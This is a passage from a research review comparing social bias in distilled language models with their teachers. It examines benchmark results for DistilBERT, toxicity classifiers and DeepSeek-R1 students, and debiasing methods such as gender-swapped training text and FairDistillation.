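ALBERT, a family of compact models that were not distilled, also combined high neutral scores with low gender-specific ones, so the pattern is not specific to distillation. The study's models with more parameters were generally better at using clues to gender and somewhat less neutral when there were none.

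In the table, plain DistilBERT got a better neutral score than BERT with counterfactual augmentation, a method designed to reduce bias. A researcher who looked only at that score would conclude that plain distillation is the better debiasing method. A fairness term would also have little room to improve the score. When Zakizadeh and colleagues applied a debiasing method to DistilBERT, its neutral score rose only from 93.55 to 94.53.

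By contrast, Silva, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards a Comprehensive Understanding and Accurate Evaluation of Societal Biases*, found higher bias in several public distilled models, including DistilBERT. They also concluded from an experiment that tests designed for word vectors, such as WEAT, are ineffective for transformers, the type of network that includes BERT and GPT-2. If they are right, the WEAT results of Hessenthaler and colleagues deserve less weight than their other results.

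### Toxicity classifiers

A weak student can also look more biased than its teacher. In *Lost in Distillation*, Chvasta, Lees and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers that flag toxic comments. Such classifiers may treat words like "gay" or "Muslim" as signs of abuse, and so flag harmless comments that mention these groups.

The teacher was a BERT model with 110 million parameters. The main student was a convolutional network with 8 million parameters, a simpler design that detects short runs of words. It was trained on comments with human labels and on others that the teacher had scored. The study also included the same small network trained without a teacher, a comparison that most studies in this area omit.

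Each score below is the probability that a classifier rates a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Civil Comments contains ordinary user comments. The long templates are artificial sentences with identity terms and random filler. HateCheck is a set of difficult hate speech cases, and Identity Swaps puts each of 23 identity terms into the same short phrases.

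| Test | BERT teacher | Distilled student | Same network, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.981 | 0.970 | 0.965 |
| Long templates | 0.983 | 0.916 | 0.923 |
| HateCheck | 0.701 | 0.575 | 0.560 |
| Identity Swaps | 0.892 | 0.754 | 0.774 |

The student is almost as good as its teacher on ordinary comments but falls much further behind on sentences built around identity terms. Chvasta and colleagues present this as a hidden drawback of distillation and suspect that the students rely too heavily on individual words. But the network trained without a teacher did about as badly, and slightly better than the student on two of the tests, so the small design seems to be the main problem. Distillation didn't fix it, though it brought the student's score on the usual test close to BERT's. Training on more teacher-scored comments helped a little, and a student trained on 20 million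 of them reached 0.791 on Identity Swaps.

Chvasta and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger, private models, and trained both teacher and student on data with added examples chosen to reduce bias. On short template sentences, the student now almost matched its teacher, scoring 0.993 against 0.994. On Identity Swaps, it still scored only 0.854 against 0.954. In one harmless test sentence, the writer said they did not know many black people. The teacher gave it a toxicity score of 0.162, and the student gave it 0.610, enough to flag it. They report that balanced data helped distilled models less than it had helped other models. Fairness terms that work by adding training examples may have the same problem, because a student may learn the correction only for sentences like those it has seen.

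### Newer and larger models

There is little evidence on current models, and the two most relevant studies do not clearly compare students with their teachers. One, the 2025 workshop paper *Does Compression Exacerbate Large Language Models' Social Bias?*, covers distillation, pruning (removing parts of the network) and quantization (storing the network's numbers less precisely) in Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral models. It measures how much a model's perplexity changes between paired prompts that differ only in how they describe a person, using about 600 descriptions across 13 characteristics.

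Compression made stereotypes worse in some models and had little effect in others. The abstract summarises the three techniques together and does not name the model each distilled model was compared with. The result therefore supports testing each compressed model separately, but it does not show that distillation adds bias.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, tested four students distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They asked each model to agree or disagree with statements such as "Rich people are smelly" and used another language model to judge the replies. With neutral instructions, the students gave stereotyped replies 10.50% of the time on average, against 4.91% for ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same size and family. Kini and colleagues suggest that distillation may pass on or amplify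 the teacher's biases. But they did not test the teacher, and other differences in training between the students and the instruction-tuned models may also contribute to the gap.

There is also a large difference between the students that the average does not show. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the percentage of stereotyped replies, first from the baseline and then from the student.

| Student | Neutral instructions | Told to hate a particular group | Told to be offensive in general |
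|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 16 → 39 | 5 → 23 | 6 → 25 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 2 → 2 | 1 → 2 | 0 → 4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0 → 1 | 79 → 22 | 1 → 2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0 → 0 | 65 → 54 | 0 → 4 |

With neutral instructions, almost all of the increase came from the smallest student. The other three averaged 1% stereotyped replies, against 0.7% for their baselines. When instructed to hate a group, the two largest students gave fewer stereotyped replies than their baselines. The smallest student may really be biased, but a weak model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would also score badly on this test.

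Kini and colleagues report average toxicity of 20.28 for the distilled students under neutral instructions, against 17.72 for the instruction-tuned models, but the second average includes a 4-billion-parameter model that has no distilled counterpart. Without that model, the baselines average 20.01, almost the same as the students. Two of the four students were more toxic than their own baselines, and the other two were less toxic.

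### What best explains the disagreement

The studies probably conflict mostly because they use different measures and test students of different quality. The results for DistilBERT are the clearest evidence that the measure matters. Silva and colleagues found it more biased than ordinary models, while Zakizadeh and colleagues found it more neutral, as did Delobelle and Berendt. All three studies tested the same public model, so differences in size, starting weights or training are unlikely to explain the conflict.

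The student's quality matters because being weak improves a model's score on some tests and worsens it on others. The table compares the scores a model would get by guessing with the students' actual scores.

| Test | Result of guessing | Students compared with teachers |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias, choice of pronoun | 50%, which looks fair | Less biased |
| DIFAIR, gender-neutral score | Close to 100, which looks fair | Less biased |
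| StereoSet in the GPT-2 experiment | Even split, which looks fair | About the same |
| Bias-NLI | 0.33, which looks biased | Often more biased at 12 to 6 layers |
| Identity Swaps | 0.5, which looks biased | More biased |
| WEAT and SEAT | Around 0, which looks fair | Often more biased at 12 to 6 layers |

In most rows, the students moved in the direction that weaker language skills would push them. WEAT and SEAT are the exception. Random vectors would average around zero on these tests, but the BERT students often scored further from zero than their teachers. These students were also nearly as accurate as their teachers, at least at 12 layers. This is the best evidence that plain distillation can really add bias, but it rests on three noisy runs and a kind of test that Silva and colleagues distrust.

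Size seems to affect bias mainly by affecting the model's quality. The 12-layer BERT students were often more biased than their teacher although they were no smaller, and DialoGPT did not become less toxic at smaller sizes. When BERT students were made very small, both their bias and their accuracy fell, as in the GPT-2 experiment. The two studies may therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Hessenthaler and colleagues saw bias rise in students that were still competent, while even the largest of Xu and Hu's students had trained on very little text.

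The role of starting weights is harder to judge. Xu and Hu's main students started with GPT-2's layers, while those in the main BERT experiment started from random values, which could account for part of the difference. Hessenthaler and colleagues showed that the choice of starting weights has a large effect, but they didn't establish which choice is fairer. They tested only four-layer students, the size at which bias usually peaked and accuracy was among the least stable.

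## Does training on gender-swapped text and predictions beat plain distillation?

Training on gender-swapped text and predictions beats plain distillation at making a student write about men and women equally often. Gupta and colleagues' method, Equitable Role Alteration, raised the average equitability ratio of a six-layer GPT-2 student to 0.901, against 0.492 for plain distillation. Most of the gain came from adding gender-swapped text to the training data, and a student that trained on swapped text after plain distillation reached 0.869. The method did not make the student's internal vectors less biased or help a classifier built on the student.

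### Swapping the words

The method uses a dictionary that pairs male words with female ones. A program replaces every listed word in each training passage with its partner, so "Your father was a drummer" becomes "Your mother was a drummer". About 78% of the passages contained a listed word, and each of those got one swapped copy.

A word and its partner may split into different numbers of GPT-2 tokens. The program therefore swaps tokens directly and records which position in the copy matches which position in the original, because the next step compares the teacher's predictions position by position.

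A dictionary swaps words without regard to context. Gupta and colleagues checked 500 swapped sentences by hand and found errors in 22 (4.4%). Most were mismatches between a name and a pronoun, such as a sentence in which the baseball player Onelki Garcia became "she". Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, point out that dictionaries can also produce ungrammatical sentences and that they miss gendered words not on their lists.

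### Merging the two predictions

The teacher model reads both versions of the passage and predicts the next word in each. Call a word's probability p in the original and q in the swapped copy. The study tried four ways of merging them into one target:

- max: log p or log q, whichever is larger
- mean: (log p + log q) / 2
- expMean: log((p + q) / 2)
- swap: log q

The program then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose only three jobs can follow "She works as a", and the teacher model gives them the probabilities in the first row below.

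| | nurse | engineer | teacher (the job) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction after "She works as a" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Prediction after "He works as a" | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| max, before rescaling | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| max | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| mean, before rescaling | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.30 |
| mean | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| expMean | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| swap | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

With max, a word keeps a high probability if it is likely in either version, so both stereotyped jobs gain at the expense of "teacher". Mean averages the logarithms, which gives the geometric mean, √(0.6 × 0.1) = 0.245 for "nurse", and favours words that are likely in both versions. ExpMean takes the ordinary average of the two probabilities. Swap gives the student the "he" prediction after "she", so the target is as lopsided as before but in the opposite direction.

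Reversing a stereotype in the teacher's predictions can help remove it from the student, because the data term still pulls the student towards the original stereotype. Suppose the training text has the same proportions as the teacher's prediction, with "nurse" in 60% of the sentences that begin "She works as a". If the loss were just two cross-entropy terms of equal weight, with no raised temperature, the student would do best by predicting the average of the text and the target. Swap would then give "nurse" and "engineer" 0.35 each, while expMean would give them 0.475 and 0.225, leaving "nurse" about twice as likely. The real loss is more complicated, but this may be why swap did best of the four with merging alone.

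Merging has no effect until a gendered word has appeared. Up to that point the passage and its copy are identical, so the teacher makes the same prediction for both. If a passage opens with "The engineer said that" and the teacher gives "he" a higher probability than "she", the student is trained on those same probabilities.

Merging may overcorrect after a gendered word. The teacher is probably more likely to predict "her" after "The woman picked up" and "his" after "The man picked up". Max and expMean would make the two pronouns about equally likely in both sentences, even though the difference here reflects grammar, not prejudice. The data term still trains the student to match pronouns to people, but the imitation term no longer does. The study's scores are poorly suited to detecting this because the equitability ratio labels a text by its single most gendered word, even if the text switches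 between "he" and "she". Perplexity averages over all words, few of which are gendered.

Gupta and colleagues merged only the teacher's output, not its internal vectors. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) applies a similar idea to the internal vectors of image classifiers. Its student learns to match the average of the teacher's vectors for an image and its counterfactual.

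### Adding the swapped text

The optional second change adds the swapped passages to the training set, which also corrects the data term. Every passage in which an engineer is "he" now has a matching one with "she", so the text is balanced within each profession as well as overall.

The study kept the original passages alongside the copies. An earlier paper on BERT, *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020), tried further training on the swapped sentences alone. This changed the model's associations more, but sometimes went too far and linked professions to the opposite gender.

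Gupta and colleagues combined the two changes in two ways, merging the teacher's predictions either on all passages or only on the original ones. The results were similar, and they report those from merging on all passages.

### Was the plain student more biased than its teacher?

The teacher was GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. The student had six layers, initialized from the teacher's even-numbered layers. It trained for three passes over a 10% sample of OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text. After training, each model generated up to 100 tokens to continue each profession prompt from BOLD.

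| Model | Perplexity | Average equitability ratio | Ratio in the worst profession group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (GPT-2 small) | 25.17 | 0.561 | 0.311 |
| Public DistilGPT-2 | 39.25 | 0.508 | 0.199 |
| The researchers' plain student | 40.88 | 0.492 | 0.237 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the distilled models are more biased than their teacher. The claim has reached a large audience through the download page for the public student, Hugging Face's *DistilGPT2*, which is downloaded about two million times a month. The page also cites Xu and Hu, who found the opposite.

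The ratios show that the text is less balanced, but not that the stereotypes are stronger. A model can also get a low ratio by writing mostly about men, whatever the profession. When Dhamala and colleagues first tested GPT-2 on BOLD, it wrote 629 male and 288 female texts across four broad groups of professions. A model that ignored the profession and always wrote in those proportions would score 0.46 in every group, which is lower than the plain student's average. So if distillation only made "he" a more common default, the student would still look more biased than its teacher. Counts of male and female texts for each profession could distinguish this from stronger stereotypes, but the study doesn't give them, and the average and worst ratio are not enough.

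The student's smaller size may not be the cause either. In a second experiment, the researchers used GPT-2 small as both teacher and student, so the student lost no layers. With predictions merged by max and no swapped text, its ratio fell from 0.561 to 0.489, almost exactly the plain student's score. Further training on this sample of web text may lower the ratio whatever the model's size. Training GPT-2 small on the same text with no fairness term would test this, but the study did not do so.

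The plain student also did slightly better than its teacher on Bias in Bios, with a gap of 0.1003 against 0.1060 and nearly the same accuracy (0.815 against 0.818). The public student's gap was 0.0982. These differences are too small to show that distillation reduces bias, but they mean the much-cited result depends on one measure.

### How much each change added

All the students below have six layers.

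| Training | Perplexity | Average ratio | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 40.88 | 0.492 | 0.237 |
| Merged predictions, mean | 40.91 | 0.499 | 0.242 |
| Merged predictions, max | 41.11 | 0.565 | 0.313 |
| Merged predictions, expMean | 41.11 | 0.576 | 0.321 |
| Merged predictions, swap | 41.22 | 0.587 | 0.303 |
| Swapped text only | 40.93 | 0.748 | 0.497 |
| Swapped text and expMean | 41.73 | 0.892 | 0.693 |
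| Swapped text and max | 41.73 | 0.901 | 0.713 |
| Public plain student, then fine-tuned on swapped text | 41.63 | 0.869 | 0.632 |

Merging alone did little. Three of the four versions brought the student back to about its teacher's level, and the fourth, mean, had almost no effect. Gupta and colleagues don't explain why. Mean may move probability away from gendered words altogether, as it moved probability to "teacher" in the example with the three jobs. The equitability ratio excludes neutral texts, so it would not reflect that change.

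Training on swapped text alone raised the ratio by 0.256 and hardly changed perplexity. The swapped copies also enlarged the training sample by about 78%. More text probably wouldn't balance the genders unless the text itself was balanced, but it may have helped keep perplexity down.

The two changes work better together. Merging by max gained 0.073 by itself and 0.153 on top of the swapped text. The researchers suggest that each change corrects a source of bias that the other leaves in place. Using both raised perplexity by about 2% compared with plain distillation.

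They also tried a method from Sheng and colleagues, which leaves the model unchanged and puts a fixed string of words, found by an automatic search, in front of every prompt. For the public student, the string was "genomes genomes Parables Nutrition Nutrition Mathematics", and the ratio reached only 0.590.

### Fine-tuning a plain student instead

The last row of the table is the most relevant to deciding whether to build fairness into distillation. For this row, the researchers further trained the public DistilGPT-2 on original and gender-swapped text, using only the data term. Its ratio was 0.869 ± 0.014, against 0.901 ± 0.019 for the full method, so the ranges overlap slightly. Perplexity was about the same.

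However, the two students did not start equal. Fine-tuning raised the public student's perplexity by 2.38, from 39.25 to 41.63, whereas the full method ended 0.85 above the researchers' own plain student. Fine-tuning that plain student instead would have been a cleaner comparison.

A second measure of quality, a larger GPT-2 model's perplexity on the students' texts, seems to favour the full method strongly. The perplexity was 521 ± 176 for the fine-tuned student and about 85 for the full method. Gupta and colleagues traced the high variance in some of these scores to extreme values in a single profession group, and they consider ordinary perplexity more reliable.

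When GPT-2 small was both teacher and student, fine-tuning did at least as well on fairness:

| Training | Perplexity | Average ratio | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-2 small) | 25.17 | 0.561 | 0.311 |
| Merged predictions, max | 26.97 | 0.489 | 0.268 |
| Swapped text, with the imitation term | 26.60 | 0.821 | 0.598 |
| Swapped text and max | 27.61 | 0.884 | 0.687 |
| Fine-tuning on swapped text, no imitation term | 28.56 | 0.899 | 0.673 |

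Fine-tuning scores slightly better on average here, while the full method scores slightly better on the worst group. The difference in perplexity is clearer, with the full method 0.95 lower. The researchers attribute this to the imitation term, which gives the student a richer training signal than the text alone.

Together, the experiments suggest that the fairness comes mainly from the swapped text. The imitation term helps preserve language quality, but it also reintroduces some of the bias when it uses the teacher's original predictions. Merging the predictions removes most of this reintroduced bias. That is a good reason to merge them when distilling anyway, but it is not strong evidence that debiasing during distillation gives a fairer student than debiasing afterwards.

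### Weaker stereotypes, or just more women?

Balanced training text could raise the ratio without weakening any stereotype. If the original model writes about men too often, a student that writes about women more often in every profession will look fairer on average, even if it still associates nurses with women and engineers with men.

The counts that Dhamala and colleagues published for GPT-2 show how much difference this could make. In the last column, the number of female texts in each group is multiplied by 2.18 to make the male and female totals equal.

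| Profession group | Male texts | Female texts | Ratio | Ratio with 2.18 times as many female texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and entertainment | 338 | 156 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Science and technology | 146 | 19 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Industry and manufacturing | 102 | 45 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| Healthcare and medicine | 43 | 68 | 0.63 | 0.29 |

The average ratio rises from 0.42 to 0.63, but the contrast between science and healthcare remains just as strong. Much of any improvement in the average could therefore come from a general increase in female texts.

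The worst group is harder to improve with a uniform change. Science leans male and healthcare leans female, so a change that helps one hurts the other. With these counts, no uniform change can lift the worst ratio above 0.29, but the full method lifted it from 0.237 to 0.713. Unless the plain student's bias had a very different pattern from GPT-2's, the method must have moved male-leaning and female-leaning professions in opposite directions, so it did weaken the associations.

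The two studies evidently generated text differently, which is a reason for caution. GPT-2's worst group scored 0.311 in the distillation study, but science and technology scored 0.13 in the original one. The plain student's own scores also suggest, though only by a narrow margin, that a uniform change could not have brought every group up to 0.713. Such a change can bring two groups up to that score only if their male-to-female ratios differ by a factor of less than 2. Since the worst group started at 0.237, every other group would have had to start below 0.47, but the average was 0.492.

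The test is still close to the training. In the enlarged text, every passage that connects a profession with one gender has a partner that connects it with the other, and the ratio measures whether the student writes about both genders equally often. The test also covers only one direction, since BOLD's prompts name a profession and the score depends on which gender the model adds. The study doesn't score prompts that name a gender and leave the profession open, such as "She works as a", the example that motivates the method.

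The ratio also covers only a small part of what these models write. In the original BOLD tests, on text from several models and from Wikipedia, only 6.57% of the texts about professions counted as male or female.

### One training run per method

The margins on the ratios come from five rounds of text generation with the same trained student. They do not include the variation from retraining the student with a different random seed.

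Bias scores can vary widely with the training seed. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) trained BERT 25 times with different seeds and used each copy to build a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. The bias score was the correlation between each system's pronoun bias for 60 occupations and the real proportions of men and women in those jobs. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds, while accuracy stayed close to 63%.

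Students that start from the same layers of the same teacher should vary less than models trained from scratch, but some variation probably remains. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models on the same data with three random seeds and found moderate differences in bias, although it studied cognitive rather than social biases.

The increase from 0.492 to 0.901 is unlikely to be due to the seed, especially as GPT-2 small improved by a similar amount. The gains from merging alone are 0.1 or less and might change with another training run. So might the small lead over fine-tuning, which did not appear with GPT-2 small.

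*The MultiBERTs* also provides independent support for training on swapped text. Further training on it lowered the average correlation from 0.423 to 0.261, with almost no change in accuracy. Comparing each model with itself before and after this training made the comparison precise, and the p-value (the probability of so large a drop by chance alone) was 0.001.

The same experiment showed no clear advantage in using swapped text from the start. The average correlation was 0.192 for the 25 models trained on it throughout and 0.256 for those that received it afterwards (p = 0.132). If *The MultiBERTs* had allowed only for differences between seeds and treated the 60 occupations as fixed, the p-value would have been 0.005, and the advantage would have looked real. The margins in the distillation study don't account for seeds or the choice of prompts. These BERT models were not distilled, but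 the result is consistent with the near-tie between the full method and later fine-tuning.

The settings used to generate text can also change a bias score. The distillation study used one setting for all models, drawing each word from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to 90%. Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, varied such settings for GPT-2 small. The share of texts that portrayed Asian people negatively ranged from 16.5% to 36.8%, depending only on how many words the program could choose from. For some pairs of groups, changing the setting reversed which group the model treated better.

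The length of the generated text also affects the result. Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, had GPT-2 continue BOLD's prompts about men and women. The texts about women were 1.07 times as toxic as those about men after 10 tokens, and 1.43 times as toxic after 50. Neither study used the equitability ratio, which may be more stable. But without tests at other settings, small differences between methods deserve little weight.

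### What did not improve

Gupta and colleagues also used CEAT to test whether the students' internal vectors were less biased, and Bias in Bios to test whether the students led to fairer guesses. In the table, 0 is ideal in every column. Positive CEAT scores mean the vectors link men with the first topic and women with the second.

| Model | CEAT: career or family | CEAT: maths or arts | CEAT: science or arts | Bias in Bios gap |
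|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.326 | −0.139 | −0.040 | 0.1060 |
| Public DistilGPT-2 | 0.584 | 0.114 | −0.078 | 0.0982 |
| Plain student | 0.314 | 0.311 | −0.065 | 0.1003 |
| Merged predictions, max | 0.245 | 0.223 | −0.113 | 0.0981 |
| Swapped text only | 0.366 | 0.274 | 0.016 | 0.1041 |
| Swapped text and max | 0.532 | 0.352 | 0.260 | 0.1020 |

The student that wrote the most balanced text did worse than the plain student on all three vector tests. Merging alone did better on two of them. GPT-2 small had the most extreme result: its score on science and arts went from −0.040 to 0.752 after training with swapped text.

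The individual scores are weak evidence. The public student and the researchers' own both come from plain distillation, yet they differ by 0.27 on the career test, which is more than the difference between the plain student and the full method. The results suggest that balanced writing did not come with better vector scores, but they don't show that the method damages the vectors.

The gap on Bias in Bios stayed near 0.1 for every model. The researchers kept the students' weights fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, using biographies in which, say, most nurses are women. A student needs to distinguish "he" from "she" to write grammatical English, so its vectors carry that information and the classifier can still use it to predict occupations.

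The researchers got better results from a much simpler step, deleting words such as "he", "she" and "Mrs" from the biographies before they trained the classifier. With DistilGPT-2, the gap fell to 0.0658 and accuracy stayed about the same, at 0.815. Changing a classifier's own training data therefore looks like a more promising way to make it fairer than adding a fairness term to the distillation loss.

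### What human readers thought

Four volunteers compared texts generated from 300 prompts by the original GPT-2 small, a version trained with Equitable Role Alteration, and a version using the method of Sheng and colleagues. On a scale from 1 (very poor) to 6 (excellent), the original averaged 3.01 and the Equitable Role Alteration version 2.71. When the volunteers ranked the three texts for each prompt, with 3 for the best, the original averaged 2.55, the Equitable Role Alteration version 2.34, and the version using Sheng and colleagues' method 1.12.

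Gupta and colleagues describe the fairer model's quality as similar to the original's. The drop in ratings is small compared with their standard deviation of about 1, but it appears in both tests. No one rated the six-layer students, so there is no human evidence on the models the method was mainly designed for.

### Race

The researchers also adapted the method to race, using four groups: African, Asian, European, and Hispanic and Latino Americans. These groups have no natural one-to-one pairing, so the program replaced names, nationalities and similar words with random ones from another group's list. It changed about 65% of the passages.

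Each student then continued BOLD's prompts about race, and a classifier judged whether the text portrayed the person positively or negatively. The table gives the ratio of positive to negative texts, which a fair model would keep the same for each group. The student in the second row has the most even ratios.

| Student | African American | Asian American | European American | Hispanic and Latino | Spread |
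|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.219 | 1.653 | 1.364 | 1.049 | 0.258 |
| Fairness-trained | 1.056 | 1.404 | 1.145 | 0.870 | 0.222 |

The study labels the last column "variance", though the figures match the standard deviation. The spread fell by 14%, which Gupta and colleagues call promising but not substantial.

Even that may overstate the improvement, because all four scores fell by about 15%, which would shrink the spread by itself. The highest score is 1.58 times the lowest in the plain student and 1.61 times the lowest in the fairness-trained student, so the disparity did not shrink in relative terms. The fairness-trained student wrote fewer positive texts about every group, and slightly more negative ones.

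The researchers suspect that crude swapping is partly to blame. The program replaces first names and surnames separately, so it can create unlikely combinations. Names also indicate race less reliably than "he" and "she" indicate gender. The word lists are American, but the program applies them to text about other parts of the world.

### Better ways to swap

Newer methods use language models to make the swapped text more natural. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) still starts from word lists, but uses a model to pick the replacement that fits the sentence. Its instructions to the model give the example of "young researcher", where "senior" is a better replacement for "young" than other words on the list, such as "oldmen".

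In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) swap the gendered words in each sentence and then have the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 rewrite the sentence with more context. They discard the 30% of rewritten sentences for which the small model's uncertainty about meaning is highest, and fine-tune the small model on the rest.

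On StereoSet, ordinary swapping lowered GPT-2's stereotype score from 63.17 to 57.34, where 50 is ideal. But it also lowered the language score, the share of cases in which GPT-2 scored a meaningful sentence above a meaningless one, from 77.46% to 69.61%. Using the richer sentences avoided most of that drop, with a language score of 75.25% and a stereotype score of 56.13. The stereotype scores are less convincing than the language scores because StereoSet contains flawed items.

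The same study reports that the richer text gave better language scores than simple swaps on four other models, including DistilBERT and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. On Bias in Bios, it was no better than simple swaps. Parihar and colleagues fine-tuned existing models rather than distilling new ones. The benefit might be smaller in distillation, because the imitation term already partly protects language quality.

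## Does forcing equal probabilities for “he” and “she” beat plain distillation?

FairDistillation (Delobelle and Berendt, 2022), which equalizes the teacher's probabilities for "he" and "she", beats plain distillation on some measures of bias and loses on others. In English, plain distillation had already brought one bias score close to zero, so the fairness term could not lower it much further. In Dutch, where the comparison is cleaner, the term cut the student's preference for "he" by 40%, but the student linked "he" to particular professions about as strongly as its teacher did.

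### Averaging the two pronouns

For every blank, an English BERT teacher assigns a probability to each of 30,522 tokens. FairDistillation looks up the entries for two paired words, computes their mean and writes it in both places. The student then imitates the altered list. Suppose the sentence is "___ is a doctor":

| | he | she | All other words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's prediction | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
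| Student's target | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

The mean is half the sum of the two probabilities, so assigning it to both words keeps their sum at 0.8. The probabilities of all other words stay the same, so the total is still 1.

The rule requires running the teacher only once per passage, whereas the method of Gupta and colleagues requires two runs. Training the Dutch student took about 40 hours per pass over the text on one graphics card, the same as plain distillation.

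The rule is also narrow. It changes the pronouns the teacher predicts near "doctor", but not the jobs it predicts after "She works as a". It ignores grammar too. English "his" corresponds to "her" in "his car" but to "hers" in "the car is his", and Dutch "zij" means both "she" and "they". Delobelle and Berendt tried more complex rules in ProbLog, a programming language for reasoning with probabilities, but applying them often took more than half a second per training example.

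### When the context settles the gender

In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) illustrate when equal probabilities make sense. A fair model should not favour "he" or "she" after "The salesperson laughed because", but it should strongly prefer "he" after "The king laughed because". FairDistillation makes the two probabilities equal in both cases. If a teacher gives "she" 0.90 and "he" 0.02 in "My sister said that ___ was tired", the student's target is 0.46 for each.

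The data term limits this damage, because the training text nearly always has "she" in such a sentence. But the term also brings back stereotypes from the text. Delobelle and Berendt accepted this risk because the term takes little compute and can provide a useful signal.

The table below shows the combined effect of the two terms. It uses the same simplifying assumptions as the earlier calculation for swapped predictions, so the student's best prediction is the average of the probabilities in the text and those in the altered target.

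| Sentence | Text: he / she | Altered target: he / she | Student's best prediction: he / she |
|---|---|---|---|
| ___ is a doctor | 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.30 |
| My sister said that ___ was tired | 0.02 / 0.90 | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.24 / 0.68 |

The difference between the pronouns halves in both sentences, from 0.40 to 0.20 and from 0.88 to 0.44. A heavier data term would preserve more of the grammar but also more of the stereotype. Changing the weights can't solve the problem because the rule treats both cases the same way.

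Delobelle and Berendt did not test whether their student still chose the right pronoun when the context made it clear. Auto-Debias, a related method that fine-tunes BERT with a loss that pushes its predictions for different groups towards each other, did badly on such a test. When Zakizadeh and colleagues ran it on their benchmark, BERT's gender-neutral score rose from 63.91 to 91.80, but its gender-specific score fell from 58.02 to 13.91, which means the model had largely stopped using clues such as "my sister".

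Separating stereotypes from facts is difficult even for methods designed to do it. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited the weights of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and measured how strongly a word's stereotypical and factual gender each affected the model's choice of pronoun. Ordinary editing removed 60% of the stereotypical effect and 51% of the factual one. A version meant to protect factual gender removed 51% of the stereotypical effect and 36% of the factual one. Veloso and Schütze (2026) suggest a reason in *GKnow*. They found that largely the same parts of the network handle both kinds of gender in Llama 3.1 and Olmo, two open language models. Switching off the neurons most involved in stereotypes sharply reduced the models' ability to predict factual gender, and the loss was not visible on some bias benchmarks.

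Another approach uses a different teacher depending on whether gender matters. Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher (2026) did this for models that take speech as input in *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods*. They first trained a version of each model to ignore the speaker's gender. They then trained a student of the original size to match this version on questions where gender should be irrelevant, such as what the speaker is doing in a kindergarten, and to match the original model on general audio tasks.

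Al Ali and colleagues measured bias by how much a speaker's gender affected the model's choice between stereotyped descriptions, with 0 as the ideal. For Qwen3-Omni, the score was 0.24 in the original, 0.10 in the gender-blind version and 0.22 in the student. The student still recognised speakers' gender 99.9% of the time. For the older Qwen2-Audio, the student's score fell further, from 0.40 to 0.23, but its accuracy at recognising gender also fell, from 81.5% to 70.4%. Al Ali and colleagues call the distillation results only partially satisfactory.

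### English results

Delobelle and Berendt compared their English student with its teacher BERT and the public DistilBERT. CoLA tests whether a model can recognise grammatical sentences, and IMDB tests whether it can tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

| Model | Log probability bias score | DisCo | CoLA | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.16 | −0.48 | 52.1 | 93.5 |
| DistilBERT | −0.27 | −0.55 | 51.3 | 92.8 |
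| FairDistillation | −0.16 | 0.25 | 38.5 | 85.5 |

The first score measures how much a well-paid job title shifts the model towards "he". With natural logarithms, BERT's score of 1.16 means that such a title typically multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.2. In DistilBERT, it multiplied the odds of "she" over "he" by 1.3, and in the FairDistillation student by 1.2. Plain distillation brought the score 0.89 closer to zero, and the fairness term brought it at most another 0.11 closer. Delobelle and Berendt themselves remark that distillation alone successfully reduced these associations.

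DisCo is more informative about the fairness term because it tests which jobs the model predicts after a gendered word, and the rule does not apply to those predictions. The FairDistillation student is the most biased of the three if lower scores are better, as the paper's table indicates, but the least biased if the best score is the one nearest to zero.

Nearness to zero is the more sensible standard, because a very negative score also means a large difference between the genders. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) gives 0 as the ideal. Delobelle and Berendt implicitly use this standard too when they describe a rise from −0.29 to −0.08 in Dutch as a reduction in bias. By this standard, though, plain distillation made the DisCo score slightly worse in both languages.

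The English student's weakness may also have improved its DisCo score, just as DistilBERT's may have improved its gender-neutral score, because both scores depend on differences between probabilities.

### Is the English comparison fair?

The two English students differ in much more than the rule:

- **Training text.** DistilBERT trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, as BERT had. The books were no longer publicly available, so Delobelle and Berendt used part of OSCAR, a collection of web pages.
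- **Starting weights.** DistilBERT began with copies of its teacher's layers, and the FairDistillation student with random values.
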